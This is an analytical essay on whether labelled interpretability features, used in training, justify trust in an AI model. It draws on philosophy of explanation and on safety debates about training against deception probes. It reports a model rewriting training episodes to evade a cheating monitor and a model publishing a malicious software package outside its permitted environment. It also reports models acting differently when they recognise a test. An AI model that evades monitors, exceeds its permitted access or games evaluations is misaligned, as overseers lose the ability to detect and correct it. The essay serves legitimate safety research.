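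Nanda, who defends this kind of research, also gives the best reply to the commenter on Benson's post. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (Nanda, 2026) points out that "gradient descent generally takes the path of least resistance". A block has to be nearly perfect only if the model can't fit the data without the blocked behaviour. In the example, suppose the model can also match the preferred answers by becoming more helpful, which takes 15 steps. After that, the gradient is small in every direction, and flattery stops at 15 units instead of 60. McGrath concedes that simply deleting a direction fails, but reports that Goodfire has found other ways of changing the gradient which training "has not routed around in our experiments so far". Inoculation prompts and preventative steering have the same aim.

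This reply refutes the strong claim that a model will always learn a blocked behaviour some other way. It doesn't refute the weaker claim that a developer can't infer that the model didn't learn a behaviour just because the activity of the feature labelled for it stayed flat. McGrath says that developers can make progress without completely understanding the model, and that seems right if progress means less flattery. But knowing some parts of the network can't establish that the model learned no flattery, because that is a claim about every part.

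### A true label on one part of the model

Suppose the label is right and the unlabelled part is negligible. A developer sees the honesty feature rise in training and concludes that the model will be honest. The developer has observed only one part of the model on the training texts, but is drawing a conclusion about how the whole model will behave in situations that training didn't cover.

Suppose the model tells the truth whenever the honesty feature affects its answer more than a feature for agreeing with the user does. Training raises the honesty feature's effect from 2 to 5 (these numbers are also invented). The agreement feature has an effect of 3 on the training prompts, so the model used to give in to the user on them and now tells the truth. Later, a furious user threatens to cancel a subscription, the agreement feature's effect reaches 7, and the model gives in again, even though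 the honesty feature is still stronger than it was before training.

Lipton found the same difficulty in linear models, which add up weighted inputs and are often considered easy to interpret. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Each weight has a plain description, but understanding what it means for the prediction requires looking at the others.

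Lipton also discusses a model that rated pneumonia patients as less likely to die if they had asthma. This was true in the data, because doctors treated patients with asthma more aggressively. If a hospital used the model to decide whom to treat first, those patients would lose the treatment that had kept them alive. The model's rule was readable and matched the data, but using it would still have been dangerous. Advocates of interpretable components can also use this example, because a doctor who reads the rule can object to it before the hospital adopts it.

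To rule out deception, a developer has to prove a negative. Nanda writes that "rigorously proving the absence of deception circuits seems incredibly hard", and asks whether one would need to understand 90% of a model, or 99%, or 99.99%. Even with 99.9% understood, Nanda wouldn't know what might emerge from "combining many things that individually make sense". Nanda would also be "shocked" if probes could give more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar kinds of cases in new generations of models. These are one researcher's forecasts from May 2025, and they concern finding deception in finished models. Applying them to training requires only a small inference, because a developer who explains a model's safety by its features also has to rule out features that would undo it. Sharkey and colleagues also list predicting behaviour in novel situations as one of the field's open problems.

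Advocates answer that ordinary training gives no account of what it changed in the model. Ho's essay describes an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that made it extremely flattering. OpenAI's expert testers had noticed before the release that something felt "off", but according to Ho they lacked tools for tracing that impression to a change in the model. A measurement showing that flattery had increased would have given them something to investigate. Nanda adds that all training optimises a proxy for the behaviour people want, and that it is unfair to expect more rigour from interpretability than from the alternatives. Passing a thousand behavioural tests doesn't guarantee safe behaviour in new situations either.

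Both replies are fair, but they show only that labels can help find faults. A rise in "flattery" is a reason to look harder even if the label is only roughly right, but neither reply justifies treating a rise in "honesty" as a reason to stop looking. Partial knowledge is better than none only if people remember that it is partial. One commenter on Nanda's 2025 post, drawing on experience in neuroscience, worried that people would become overconfident that their methods catch everything and make decisions on that basis.

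Some researchers have stopped aiming for complete understanding. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, describes how the DeepMind team turned to work that it can check against measurable tasks. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* accepts that such work has value but objects that "usefulness is not the same as understanding". Sceptics can therefore grant that a method is useful, that its labels are true and that it beats ordinary training, and still point out that nobody has explained why the whole model is safe. This is their hardest argument to answer because it relies on so few assumptions.

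### Choosing which features to report

A training update changes thousands of features, and people will read about perhaps ten of them. Suppose a dictionary has 16,000 features, and 160 of them have labels that sound like virtues, such as "admitting uncertainty" or "concern for others". If training moved every feature up or down at random, about 80 of those 160 would rise. After any training run, even one that made the model worse, a developer could publish the ten largest rises as an account of what the model learned, and a critic could publish the ten largest falls from the same run.

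Researchers can arrive at a convincing but misleading story without being dishonest. Potts describes how they start with an intuition about what an experiment should show, then adjust the setup when it shows something else, "hill-climbing towards a particular outcome". This is easy in large networks, which contain so much structure that a powerful enough method will find a direction to match almost any concept, even if the weights are random. Potts applies this criticism both to autoencoders and to methods from Potts's own research group. Lipton compares misleading explanations to those given in college admissions, where talk of "leadership" or "originality" has often disguised racial or gender discrimination. Such explanations are easy to support, since most applicants' files contain some evidence of leadership.

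Advocates can reply that developers also choose which benchmarks to report, so the temptation isn't unique to labels. McGrath's proposal to have a language model read every update would help somewhat, since no person would have to pick ten features in advance. But people would still write the principles the model applies, and they would read its summary rather than the full list.

Potts suggests a more direct remedy, testing whether a finding holds in new cases. In Potts's experience, the structure that methods find in random networks doesn't generalise in any meaningful way. The test needs cases that researchers haven't used to fit the method, and it may not expose every false finding, because Potts cites a proof that very powerful non-linear methods can find arbitrary structure in a network. Still, it solves much of the problem for the simpler methods that developers use in training. If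 a developer names the features that should move before training starts, says what the model will then do, and reports every feature that moved, the developer has little room to choose a flattering account. The argument still applies fully to accounts that a developer puts together after seeing the results, particularly if the developer also sells the method.

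## Two views that rest trust on something else

Advocates and sceptics of training with labelled features disagree about whether the labels give us a reason to trust the resulting model. There are two other views of what would justify that trust. One is that interpretability can show whether a model is safe, but only if developers keep it out of training. The other is that trust should rest on a record of reliable results, whether or not anyone can explain them.

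### Interpretability as an independent check

Eliezer Yudkowsky made an early case for keeping interpretability out of training in *AGI Ruin* (2022), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe. He argued that developers who train a model against a detector of "unaligned thoughts" select partly for better thoughts and partly for bad thoughts that are harder to detect, so "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

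In March 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, turned this into a rule and called breaking it "the most forbidden technique". The rule allows developers to train on a model's final output, but never on what a tool shows about how the model reached that output, because they need the tool to detect misbehavior. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, quotes the rule in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (February 2026) and calls the argument "100% right", but then describes a possible exception.

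Suppose a model can represent deception in ten equally likely ways, and a probe detects eight of them. The probe initially catches 80% of deceptive models, so a clean reading is fairly good evidence of honesty. If a developer then trains the model with a penalty for being flagged by the probe until it is no longer flagged, any deception that remains must take one of the two forms the probe misses, and a clean reading is no longer evidence of honesty. The model may well be more honest than before, but the developer can't use the probe to find out.

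The argument applies more to some kinds of interpretable components than to others. Shaping rewards with a probe and choosing data by which features fire both feed a tool's readings back into training. An inoculation prompt doesn't, because it only adds words to the training examples.

When Goodfire published McGrath's essay on intentional design in February 2026, critics applied Mowshowitz's rule to it. Benson asked in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* whether the company was managing the risk. One commenter answered that the technique is forbidden "because it trains away your ability to interpret", and another compared the essay to a clever design for a perpetual motion machine. McGrath had already called this problem "a real tension" in the essay.

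### What a detector is worth in training and in testing

Nanda had already argued that all training optimises some proxy for good behaviour, and sees no principled reason to allow training on outputs but forbid it on activations. Nanda thinks the answer depends on facts that nobody has established, such as whether a new probe would still work on a model trained against an old one. Nanda worries more about retraining the probe throughout the run than about keeping it frozen, because retraining is more likely to leave the model with no representation that any probe can read.

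Nanda also doubts that interpretability is good enough to serve as a test yet, and doesn't trust any existing lie detector. If he is right, keeping interpretability out of training protects little. This argument has some merit, because a noisy training signal can still help when its errors tend to average out over many examples, whereas a test before release has to be right about one model. But errors average out only if they are random, and Yudkowsky's argument is about errors that training selects for.

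How strongly training favours behaviour that the tools miss depends on the method. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (March 2026) accepts Yudkowsky's point but argues that some methods may improve behaviour much faster than they make the tools less reliable. Suppose a model makes 32 attempts at a task and cheats in 16 of them, and the probe misses one of the cheats. Of the 17 attempts that the probe doesn't flag, 16 are honest, so a reward that penalises flagged attempts mostly reinforces honesty. If the developer instead adds the probe's output to the loss, so that training can adjust the activations directly, the easiest solution is for the model to shift its activations slightly and keep cheating.

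The reward calculation changes if honest attempts never succeed at the task, because the only successful attempts the probe doesn't flag are then the cheats it misses. Training reinforces those cheats. This is another case of Nanda's point about the path of least resistance, that a detector is safer to train on when the model has a good alternative to the behaviour it detects.

A commenter on the March essay proposed a way to compare training on a detector with testing on it. Let a be the probability that a training run produces an aligned model, c the probability that it produces a misaligned model that the test catches, and u the probability that it produces a misaligned model that the test misses. If the developer discards every model that fails and trains another, the probability that the model they finally accept is misaligned is

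- u / (a + u)

If a is 60%, c is 30% and u is 10%, this comes to 10/70, or about 14%. Suppose the developer instead trains on the detector, so that every model passes. A share s of the models that the test would have caught become misaligned in a way the test misses, and the rest become aligned. The probability of accepting a misaligned model is then u + s × c, or 10% + 30% × s, which is below 14% only if s is less than one in seven. Training on the detector therefore beats discarding the models that fail only if it aligns more than six in seven of them.

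But developers can seldom throw away a large model and start again. They usually adjust it and test it again, which also selects for passing the test, so keeping a tool out of the reward is not enough to keep it independent. Anthropic warns in an April 2026 risk update on its Claude Mythos Preview model that frequent adjustment against the same evaluations can have an effect similar to training on them.

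### Training with some tools and testing with others

In the Goodfire essay, McGrath proposes training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another. Training tools must use little compute because they run on every example, so McGrath suggests autoencoders and similar methods. The test before release happens once, so it can use slow tools that need much more compute, such as models that answer questions about another model's activations, or AI agents that investigate a model at length.

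The plan works only if the tools have different blind spots. Suppose a second probe also detects eight of the ten forms of deception. After training against the first probe, only two forms remain. The second probe catches both if its blind spots are different from the first probe's, and neither if they are the same. In either case, both probes would have scored 80% before training. McGrath concedes that interpretability tools may have to share some assumptions, such as superposition, and that this limits how different they can be. McGrath also describes all solutions to the problem as "currently hypothetical".

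*The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden* (July 2026) turns the idea into a general rule that developers may train on any proxy, including activations, if they hold back other measures that aren't correlated with it. Correlation here can mean that two measures share blind spots, or that training against one also degrades the other. Developers can look for shared blind spots by checking whether both measures miss the same known cases of deception. To find out whether the measures degrade together, they have to train a model against one of them.

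The July essay also argues for using probes rather than monitors of a model's written reasoning as training signals. Developers can hold back probes trained on other layers or other data, and train new ones afterwards. If a penalty on written reasoning moves some of the reasoning into the activations, no monitor of the text will find it.

McGrath is optimistic about this plan mostly because AI agents for interpretability may become very capable. McGrath also thinks a model may represent things in ways that autoencoders can't recover, and so has more hope for highly expressive tools, such as models that answer questions about activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes one such tool, made by training Claude to explain its own activations. According to Anthropic, the tool revealed that Mythos Preview was thinking about how to avoid detection while cheating on a training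 task. But in a later assessment of four security incidents, Anthropic warns that these tools can confabulate. They may catch some of what autoencoders miss, but they are more likely to give a fluent but false account.

Byrnes's exception would remove the need for a second set of tools by limiting what training can change. People feel bad when they believe that a distant friend is suffering, so Byrnes argues that the brain's reward system must somehow read our beliefs. The brain learns beliefs by predicting the world and uses reward to shape desires, so the reward can't directly alter the beliefs it depends on, and feeling bad doesn't teach us to believe that our friend is fine. Language models don't separate the learning of beliefs and desires in this way, and Byrnes thinks that training them on interpretability in the straightforward way is almost certainly a very bad idea.

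Within days Byrnes added a correction. If an AI already has a plan for deceiving people that the detector misses, and happens to try it, reward will reinforce the plan. Separating beliefs from desires stops training from creating such plans directly, but training can still select them. Byrnes also concedes that human sympathy is less dependable than it looks in theory. A commenter suggested applying these rewards only to the parameters responsible for desires, but was unsure that a language model has such parameters. For now, the exception gives little support to Goodfire's methods.

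### How Anthropic uses interpretability as evidence

If interpretability is worth protecting as a test, it should affect whether developers trust their models. Anthropic's 2026 documents show how one leading developer uses it.

A third-party summary, *White-Box Interpretability*, describes the analysis of Mythos Preview. Researchers trained an autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model and used gradients to identify the features that mattered for its behaviour. They gave these features labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 sometimes acts recklessly for a user's sake, and that interpretability analyses "indicate that it is aware that these actions are transgressive". It would be hard to tell from behaviour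 alone whether a model knows it is breaking a rule or has misunderstood the rule. However, the reliability of the finding depends on how accurate the labels are.

Anthropic also tries to keep its checks independent. The April risk update describes audits and monitoring as a "test set" that developers don't train against. When these reveal a problem, staff build a simple evaluation that recreates it and use that evaluation to compare possible fixes. The training data for the fix come from a third source.

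An independent check depends on good engineering as well as good intentions. Anthropic says that it doesn't train against monitoring of activations or written reasoning (chain of thought, or CoT), with two exceptions, both involving written reasoning. Some training data had passed through filters that could read the reasoning, and a technical error exposed the reasoning to the reward code in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The same error had affected two earlier models. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that a company's safety assessments become untrustworthy if it can't be confident that its procedures are working.

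An exercise in the April update shows why the separation matters. Anthropic's monitor for training episodes reliably flagged certain kinds of cheating. Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to rewrite those episodes so that the monitor would be less likely to detect the cheating. After a single rewrite, the monitor still rated every tested kind of cheating as severe. When the model could make up to 50 attempts and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the rewrites fell below that threshold. Anthropic doesn't train against the monitor, so it considers the second condition unrealistically harsh.

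Even with these precautions, Anthropic gives interpretability a modest role. The contents list of one of its risk reports puts this work under "exploratory" investigations. In the assessment of the security incidents, Anthropic says it places most trust in a model's written reasoning and its answers to follow-up questions. It is less certain about interpretability results because they depend more on details of the method. For Mythos 5, interpretability results only "weakly suggested" that some of the model's statements didn't match its internal state. This supports Nanda's doubt about how much there currently is to protect. In these documents, Anthropic bases its trust in a model mainly on what the model has done and written.

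### Trust based on a record of results

Some philosophers think that trust should rest on tested performance. Alex John London, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and that it is still unclear why lithium stabilises mood. Trials showed that the drugs worked. Medicine has also adopted harmful treatments because doctors had a plausible theory of why they should help. London concludes that regulators should demand evidence of accuracy and reliability for a specific use, and shouldn't sacrifice accuracy for an explanation.

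Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma, in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021), base a similar conclusion on reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Under their "computational reliabilism", people can be justified in believing an algorithm's results without seeing how it reached them. Evidence of reliability includes formal checks of the software, tests of whether results hold up when conditions vary, expert knowledge and a history of successes and failures. They argue that making an algorithm transparent doesn't solve the problem of trust, since we would then need a reason to trust whatever made it transparent. An autoencoder used to interpret a model, for example, is itself a trained network, so we would need a reason to trust it too.

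Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) argues that people who want interpretability in order to justify a decision or detect discrimination may have other ways to do so, such as examining the data and the outcomes. On this view, a developer who wants a model to flatter less should measure how much it flatters. Whether the developer used a feature labelled "flattery" to reduce it matters no more than whether a drug's inventor had the right theory of how the drug works.

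Ferrao and colleagues' adapter is some evidence for this view, because an ordinary maths benchmark was needed to reveal the damage to the larger model's arithmetic.

### Situations the record doesn't cover

A record of success is weaker evidence than it may seem. If each use of a model has probability p of going wrong, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. After 3,000 tests without a failure, we can rule out only failure rates above about one in 1,000, with 95% confidence. A model that has a million conversations a day could still fail in up to about 1,000 of them. Even this limit holds only if the tests are a random sample of later use, which they can't be if later use includes situations nobody has thought of.

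A model's record can mislead badly, as the four incidents that Anthropic investigated show. In each, Anthropic told a model that it was in a simulated hacking exercise without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected to the internet. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in the public repository from which most Python software comes, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of misconduct this severe. The model's behaviour was described in the June system card as roughly comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model, but Mythos 5 did unusually badly in later tests aimed at the behaviours seen in the incidents.

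How reliable these models appear depends on which situations we count as relevant. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found four incidents, or one per 120 million. In an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts in which a model might have reached the internet during a cybersecurity test, it found three, or one per 47,000. When Anthropic built a replica of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Philosophers call the problem of choosing among such records of results the generality problem for reliabilism. To choose the right record, we need to know which situations are alike for the model, and that requires some understanding of why it acts as it does.

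The understanding doesn't have to come from labels, though. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 transcript from the point where the model was about to commit to the attack, adding clearer signs that the internet was real. These signs raised the share of runs in which the model said the internet was or might be real from about 11% to 88%. With or without them, it still acted outside its permitted environment in about 45% of runs. Without requiring anyone to read activations, the replays gave good evidence that the model's stated belief had little influence on its actions at that point.

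A model that behaves differently when tested poses a harder problem. Suppose a model recognises 95% of tests and behaves well in all of them, but misbehaves in 2% of the situations it takes to be real. Testers will see misbehaviour in 0.1% of tests, a twentieth of the true rate, and running more tests of the same kind will make them more confident in the wrong figure. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. Mythos 5's answers also depended on who it thought would read them. It acknowledged possible real-world harm in 27% of its answers when told that they were private, and in 13% otherwise. London's examples don't settle this case, because being in a trial doesn't make a drug work better.

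Defenders of the record can reply that developers should keep collecting results after release and limit a model to tasks they have tested it on, as London recommends for medicine. This is sensible for a system that reads X-rays, but a general assistant has no fixed list of tasks. A record from earlier models helps only if the new model resembles them. In its April update, Anthropic counts experience with earlier models as evidence that its training doesn't produce coherently misaligned models, but gives this argument less weight than in previous reports.

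### What would justify trust in a model trained on labels

Suppose a developer penalises a feature labelled "flattery" during training and reports that it hardly fires in the finished model. Someone who wants an independent check would give this result almost no weight, because training aimed to produce it. They would want evidence from tools that had no influence on training or on the choice between versions of the model. The developer would need to show that those tools can find flattery in models known to flatter, perhaps in audits of models with planted flaws, and that they don't miss the same kinds of flattery as the penalised feature. The developer would also have to disclose how often they had adjusted the model after testing it.

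Someone who bases trust on track records would ask how models trained this way have behaved in similar use, compared with conventionally trained models, and whether other abilities suffered. They wouldn't mind if the feature's label turned out to be wrong. They could also trust the feature's readings if these had repeatedly predicted faults that people later confirmed. But that record would have to come from models trained in the same way, because a feature that is accurate on ordinary models may become inaccurate once developers train against it.

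Suppose a developer has used every available tool in training and has released a hundred well-behaved models. A reliabilist would say that this record justifies trusting the next model on similar tasks. A defender of independent checks would answer that the developer has no way left to find a fault that hasn't yet appeared in behaviour.

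## What separates an explanation from a convincing story

Advocates of training with labelled features argue for claims like "This model is safe because training raised its honesty feature and lowered its deception feature." They need the labels to explain the model's safety, whereas people who trust a model for its record, or because it passed an independent check, do not. Philosophers of science have argued for almost eighty years about what makes a claim like this an explanation. They never agreed on one theory, but their objections to each other's theories yield four tests that we can apply to the claim without choosing a theory.

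An explanation assumes that the thing it explains is true, just as "the bridge fell because its bolts rusted" assumes that the bridge fell. But developers usually don't know yet whether their model is safe, and want to infer it from the features. To make the sentence testable, we can replace "safe" with something they can observe. Suppose the model lied in 20% of test conversations before training and lies in 2% now, and the sentence is meant to explain the drop.

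### The feeling of understanding

Most people accept an explanation when it feels right. Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, argues that this feeling is weak evidence of truth because it comes partly from overconfidence and from hindsight bias, which makes an outcome seem to have been foreseeable once we know it. Many false theories have felt right. Trout points out that alchemists surely had the feeling, and so did the Roman physician Galen when he traced a patient's melancholy to black bile. Darwin also found natural selection a very satisfying explanation, and he was right, so the feeling accompanies both good and bad theories. Scientists may be no better than other people at judging how deeply they understand something, according to *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009).

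The sentence about honesty easily produces this feeling because we already explain people's behaviour by their honesty. If we replace the labels with numbers, it becomes "This model lies less because training raised feature 4,102 and lowered feature 977." Most of the feeling disappears, although the sentence still describes the same changes in the network.

The philosopher Henk de Regt replied to Trout in 2004 that intelligibility is different from a feeling of understanding. For de Regt, a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can use it, for instance by seeing roughly what follows from it without doing the full calculation. Someone who thinks of a gas as moving molecules can see that heating it in a sealed container will raise the pressure. Other people can check whether someone has this skill. De Regt holds that scientists can't explain anything with a theory they can't use, so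 he considers intelligibility necessary for scientific understanding.

This reply gives labels a legitimate use. An accurate list of changes to 16,000 numbered features would help almost no one, but labels might let a developer reason with it. The developer would still have to show that skill by getting answers right. *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* describes Trout's account as objective and de Regt's as pragmatic, but places both among theories that identify understanding with what people can do, such as answering questions and making predictions. On either view, a developer who finds the sentence illuminating hasn't yet shown that they understand the model.

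### From laws to relevance

In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that to explain something is to deduce it from true premises, at least one of which is a law of nature that the deduction needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of deducing where Mars will be from Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and their present positions and velocities. In this form, the sentence about the model becomes an argument:

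- Law: whenever training raises a model's honesty feature and lowers its deception feature, the model lies less.
- Condition: training did this to this model.
- Conclusion: this model lies less.

Nobody has established such a law, and it would probably have exceptions, since other features also affect whether a model lies. Hempel later allowed for statistical laws, so an explanation could succeed by showing that the outcome was highly probable.

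Two counterexamples did lasting damage to this theory. In the first, a witch hexes some table salt. All hexed salt dissolves in water, so we can deduce that a hexed sample will dissolve, but the hex has nothing to do with why it dissolves. The philosopher Wesley Salmon remarked that irrelevancies are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations". In the second, we know the angle of the sun and the laws of light, so we can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the height of the pole, or the height of the pole from the length of the shadow. Only the first deduction explains anything, because the shadow has no effect on the pole's height.

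Salmon's first remedy for the hexed salt was to require statistical relevance. If A is the group we are considering, a factor C is relevant to an outcome B when

- P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A)

In a hypothetical set of 100 training runs that differ only in the random order of the data, the two features change as described in 60 runs, and 54 of those 60 models lie less afterwards. The change in the features therefore makes the improvement 90% probable, which would meet Hempel's standard. But if 36 of the other 40 models also lie less, the probability is 90% whether or not the features change, so the change is as irrelevant to the improvement as the witch's hex.

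The **relevance test** asks whether the cited factor makes a difference to the outcome. To pass, the sentence needs evidence that improvement was greater in models whose features moved than in otherwise similar models whose features didn't, or that ablating the features shrinks the improvement. A graph of the honesty feature rising during training isn't enough, because it contains no comparison.

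### Changing the feature and nothing else

Statistical relevance doesn't distinguish a cause from its effect. A flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow, but each is statistically relevant to the other. Similarly, a language model processes its own answer as it writes, so if it became honest for some other reason, a feature that fires on honest text would fire more often. The increase would then be an effect of the improvement.

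Better training data could also be a common cause, raising the honesty feature and separately teaching the model to check its facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that statistical relevance can't distinguish B causing both A and C from A causing B, which then causes C.

James Woodward's interventionism deals with both problems by defining causation in terms of what would happen in an experiment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* gives the basic idea that C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability. An intervention is a manipulation that can affect E only through C, as in a randomised trial. Lengthening a flagpole's shadow by moving a lamp, for example, does not change the flagpole's height. An explanation should also show how the outcome would change if the cause took other values, which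 Woodward calls answering "what-if-things-had-been-different questions".

Most such answers hold only within limits. Under Hooke's law, a stretched spring pulls back with a force proportional to how far it is stretched, but the law fails if the spring is stretched too far. We can still use the law to explain how the spring behaves if we know the range in which it holds.

Applied to the model, the account makes several claims that developers can check. If the two features explain the drop in lying from 20% to 2%, steering them back to their old levels in the trained model should bring the rate back towards 20%, and steering them halfway should give something in between. Steering them to their new levels in the starting model should reduce its lying. If restoring the old levels raises the rate only from 2% to 5%, the features account for roughly 3 of the 18 percentage points, and something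 else explains most of the improvement. (This sum is only approximate because the features may interact with other changes.)

The **intervention test** asks whether changing the cited factor alone changes the outcome as the account says. Changing one factor alone is difficult because directions in a model's activations overlap. In the preventative steering experiments by Grant and colleagues, for instance, a vector for malice also hindered a model from learning to write in capitals. Supporting the claim that a direction causes lying therefore requires an experiment in which lying rises or falls as stated and by about the stated amount, other behaviours stay much the same, and random directions of equal strength don't have the same effect. These results must also hold over a range of steering strengths.

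### How a model could work and how it does

A trial can show that a drug works without showing how. Philosophers who study mechanisms want an explanation to identify a system's parts, how they are organised, and the steps that produce the outcome. Craver's *When mechanistic models explain* distinguishes accounts of how something could work from accounts of how it actually works. For example, people can multiply numbers using two sticks marked with logarithmic scales, but most people don't multiply that way. An account of how a system could work may suggest good experiments, but it doesn't explain the system until someone shows that the parts exist and do what the account requires.

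Craver also warns about filler terms, words such as "encode", "process" and "represent" that can stand in for a step nobody understands. They are harmless as placeholders, but people who forget that they are placeholders have "only an illusion of understanding". "Honesty feature" may be a filler term. Saying that a model tells the truth because of its honesty feature leaves out how a stronger feature changes the later layers, and how those layers change the words. If the label only means "whatever makes this model tell the truth", the explanation is circular.

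Craver illustrates why mechanisms matter in practice with experiments by the psychologist Daniel Povinelli, in which chimpanzees used a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube with a trap in its floor. Three of seven learned to avoid the trap by inserting the stick at the end further from the peanut. When Povinelli turned the tube over, which made the trap harmless, they still used the end further from the peanut. They seem to have learned a rule that worked without learning why it worked. Developers who know only that models lie less when a certain feature rises are in a similar position, and they won't know when that rule no longer applies in a new situation.

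Kola Ayonrinde of the UK AI Security Institute and Louis Jaburi have adapted these ideas to neural networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, require an explanation of a network to meet four conditions:

- **Model-level:** it concerns the network itself, not the larger system around it. The sentence meets this condition as far as the features go, but people use models inside systems with hidden instructions, filters and tools, and "safe" usually describes the whole system.
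- **Ontic:** it refers to real things inside the model. The two features must therefore be parts of the network's computation, not just convenient ways for people to summarise it.
- **Causal-mechanistic:** it traces an unbroken chain of causes from start to finish. The sentence names one link.
- **Falsifiable:** it makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong. As it stands, the sentence could survive almost anything, since a developer could blame any later lie on some other feature.

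They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the model's own. The sticks give the same answers as a person multiplying but reach them by different steps, so they are behaviourally but not explanatorily faithful.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for deciding whether activations represent something, such as honesty. First, the activations must carry information about whether a statement is honest. Second, the model must use that information, so removing it should hurt the model's performance. Third, the activations must be able to misrepresent, so transplanting them from an honest passage into a lie should make the model more likely to treat the lie as honest. A probe that detects honesty well shows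 only that the first criterion is met.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers use the word "feature" for two different things: the vehicle, which is the pattern inside the network, and the content, which is what the pattern represents. A training log that shows the honesty feature rising measures the vehicle. Saying that the pattern represents honesty is a further claim about content, and philosophers have long disputed what makes such claims true. Williams and colleagues ask why a state might represent cats and not cat-shaped things. We can similarly ask why the honesty feature should represent being honest rather than merely sounding honest.

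Williams and colleagues also doubt that a network has one true set of parts. Autoencoders of different sizes split a model into coarser or finer features, and many researchers treat this as a sign that they haven't found the right set. Williams and colleagues reply that biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without calling only one level real, and that researchers should judge a set of features by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. This weakens the sceptics' objection that many dictionaries fit the same activations. The honesty feature needn't belong to the only correct dictionary, as long as changing it has the effects that the sentence implies. But a developer who chooses a dictionary for its usefulness still has to show that it helps predict lies, which takes different evidence from showing that it reconstructs activations well.

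### Comparing the account with its rivals

An account can cite a real cause and still answer the wrong question. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen argued that explanations answer questions of the form "Why this rather than that?" Someone who asks why an electrical conductor is warped may want to know why it is warped when another one isn't, or why it is warped now when it used to be straight. We can ask at least three such questions about the model:

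- Why does it lie less than it did before training? The change in the two features may be a good answer.
- Why does it lie less than a conventionally trained model? The features answer this only if conventional training moves them less.
- Why does it tell the truth everywhere, rather than only where testers are likely to catch a lie? A rise in the honesty feature on test conversations is no answer, because it would look the same in both cases.

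Someone worried about safety usually wants to know the third, and the sentence is most convincing as an answer to the first.

Van Fraassen also held that what counts as a relevant answer depends on the context, including the interests of the person asking. Salmon and Philip Kitcher objected that this lets almost any answer count as relevant. An astrologer could define a relation of "astral influence" and use it to explain the time of someone's death by the positions of the planets. Van Fraassen can reply that modern science rules out astral influence. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this reply gives little guidance when scientists themselves dispute whether a theory explains something. Researchers are having this kind of dispute about labels. The audience can decide which contrast it cares about, but experiments are needed to determine whether the features account for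 it.

Van Fraassen's demand that an answer compare well with other answers is more useful here. The philosopher Peter Lipton (not the Lipton who wrote *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*) distinguished the likeliest explanation, which the evidence supports best, from the loveliest, which would give us the most understanding if it were true. "Opium puts people to sleep because it has a dormitive power" is very likely but gives us no understanding, while many conspiracy theories would tie a great many facts together but are unlikely. Lipton thought that loveliness is often a guide to likeliness, but whether it is one here depends on what makes the account lovely. A second paper by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), separates the properties that indicate truth from those that scientists happen to value. A familiar moral word in a label is attractive, but nobody has shown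 that it indicates truth.

If a model lies less after training, the training may have made it more honest. A less appealing explanation is that training made it vaguer, so its answers contain fewer claims that could be lies. If each explanation makes the observed drop in lying 90% likely, the drop multiplies the odds between them by 0.9/0.9, or 1, and favours neither. Developers need cases where the explanations predict different behaviour, such as questions with a specific and unwelcome true answer. Suppose the model would give such an answer 80% of the time if training made it more honest, but 20% of the time if training made it vaguer. Each specific answer then multiplies the odds in favour of honesty by 4, and three in a row multiply them by 64, if the questions are independent.

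In 1979, Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin accused evolutionary biologists of never looking for such cases. They said these biologists divided an animal into traits and invented a story about how natural selection favoured each one. If a story failed, the biologists replaced it with another, and they needed only plausibility to accept one. Critics call these accounts just-so stories, after Rudyard Kipling's tales about how animals got their features. Gould and Lewontin argued that some traits are by-products, like the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the tapering spaces that inevitably form where a dome rests on arches. The mosaics in them fit so well that a visitor might think the architect had designed the spaces to hold them. The two also warned against confusing a trait's present use with its origin. Even if tyrannosaurs used their tiny front legs in courtship, that wouldn't explain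 why the legs became so small.

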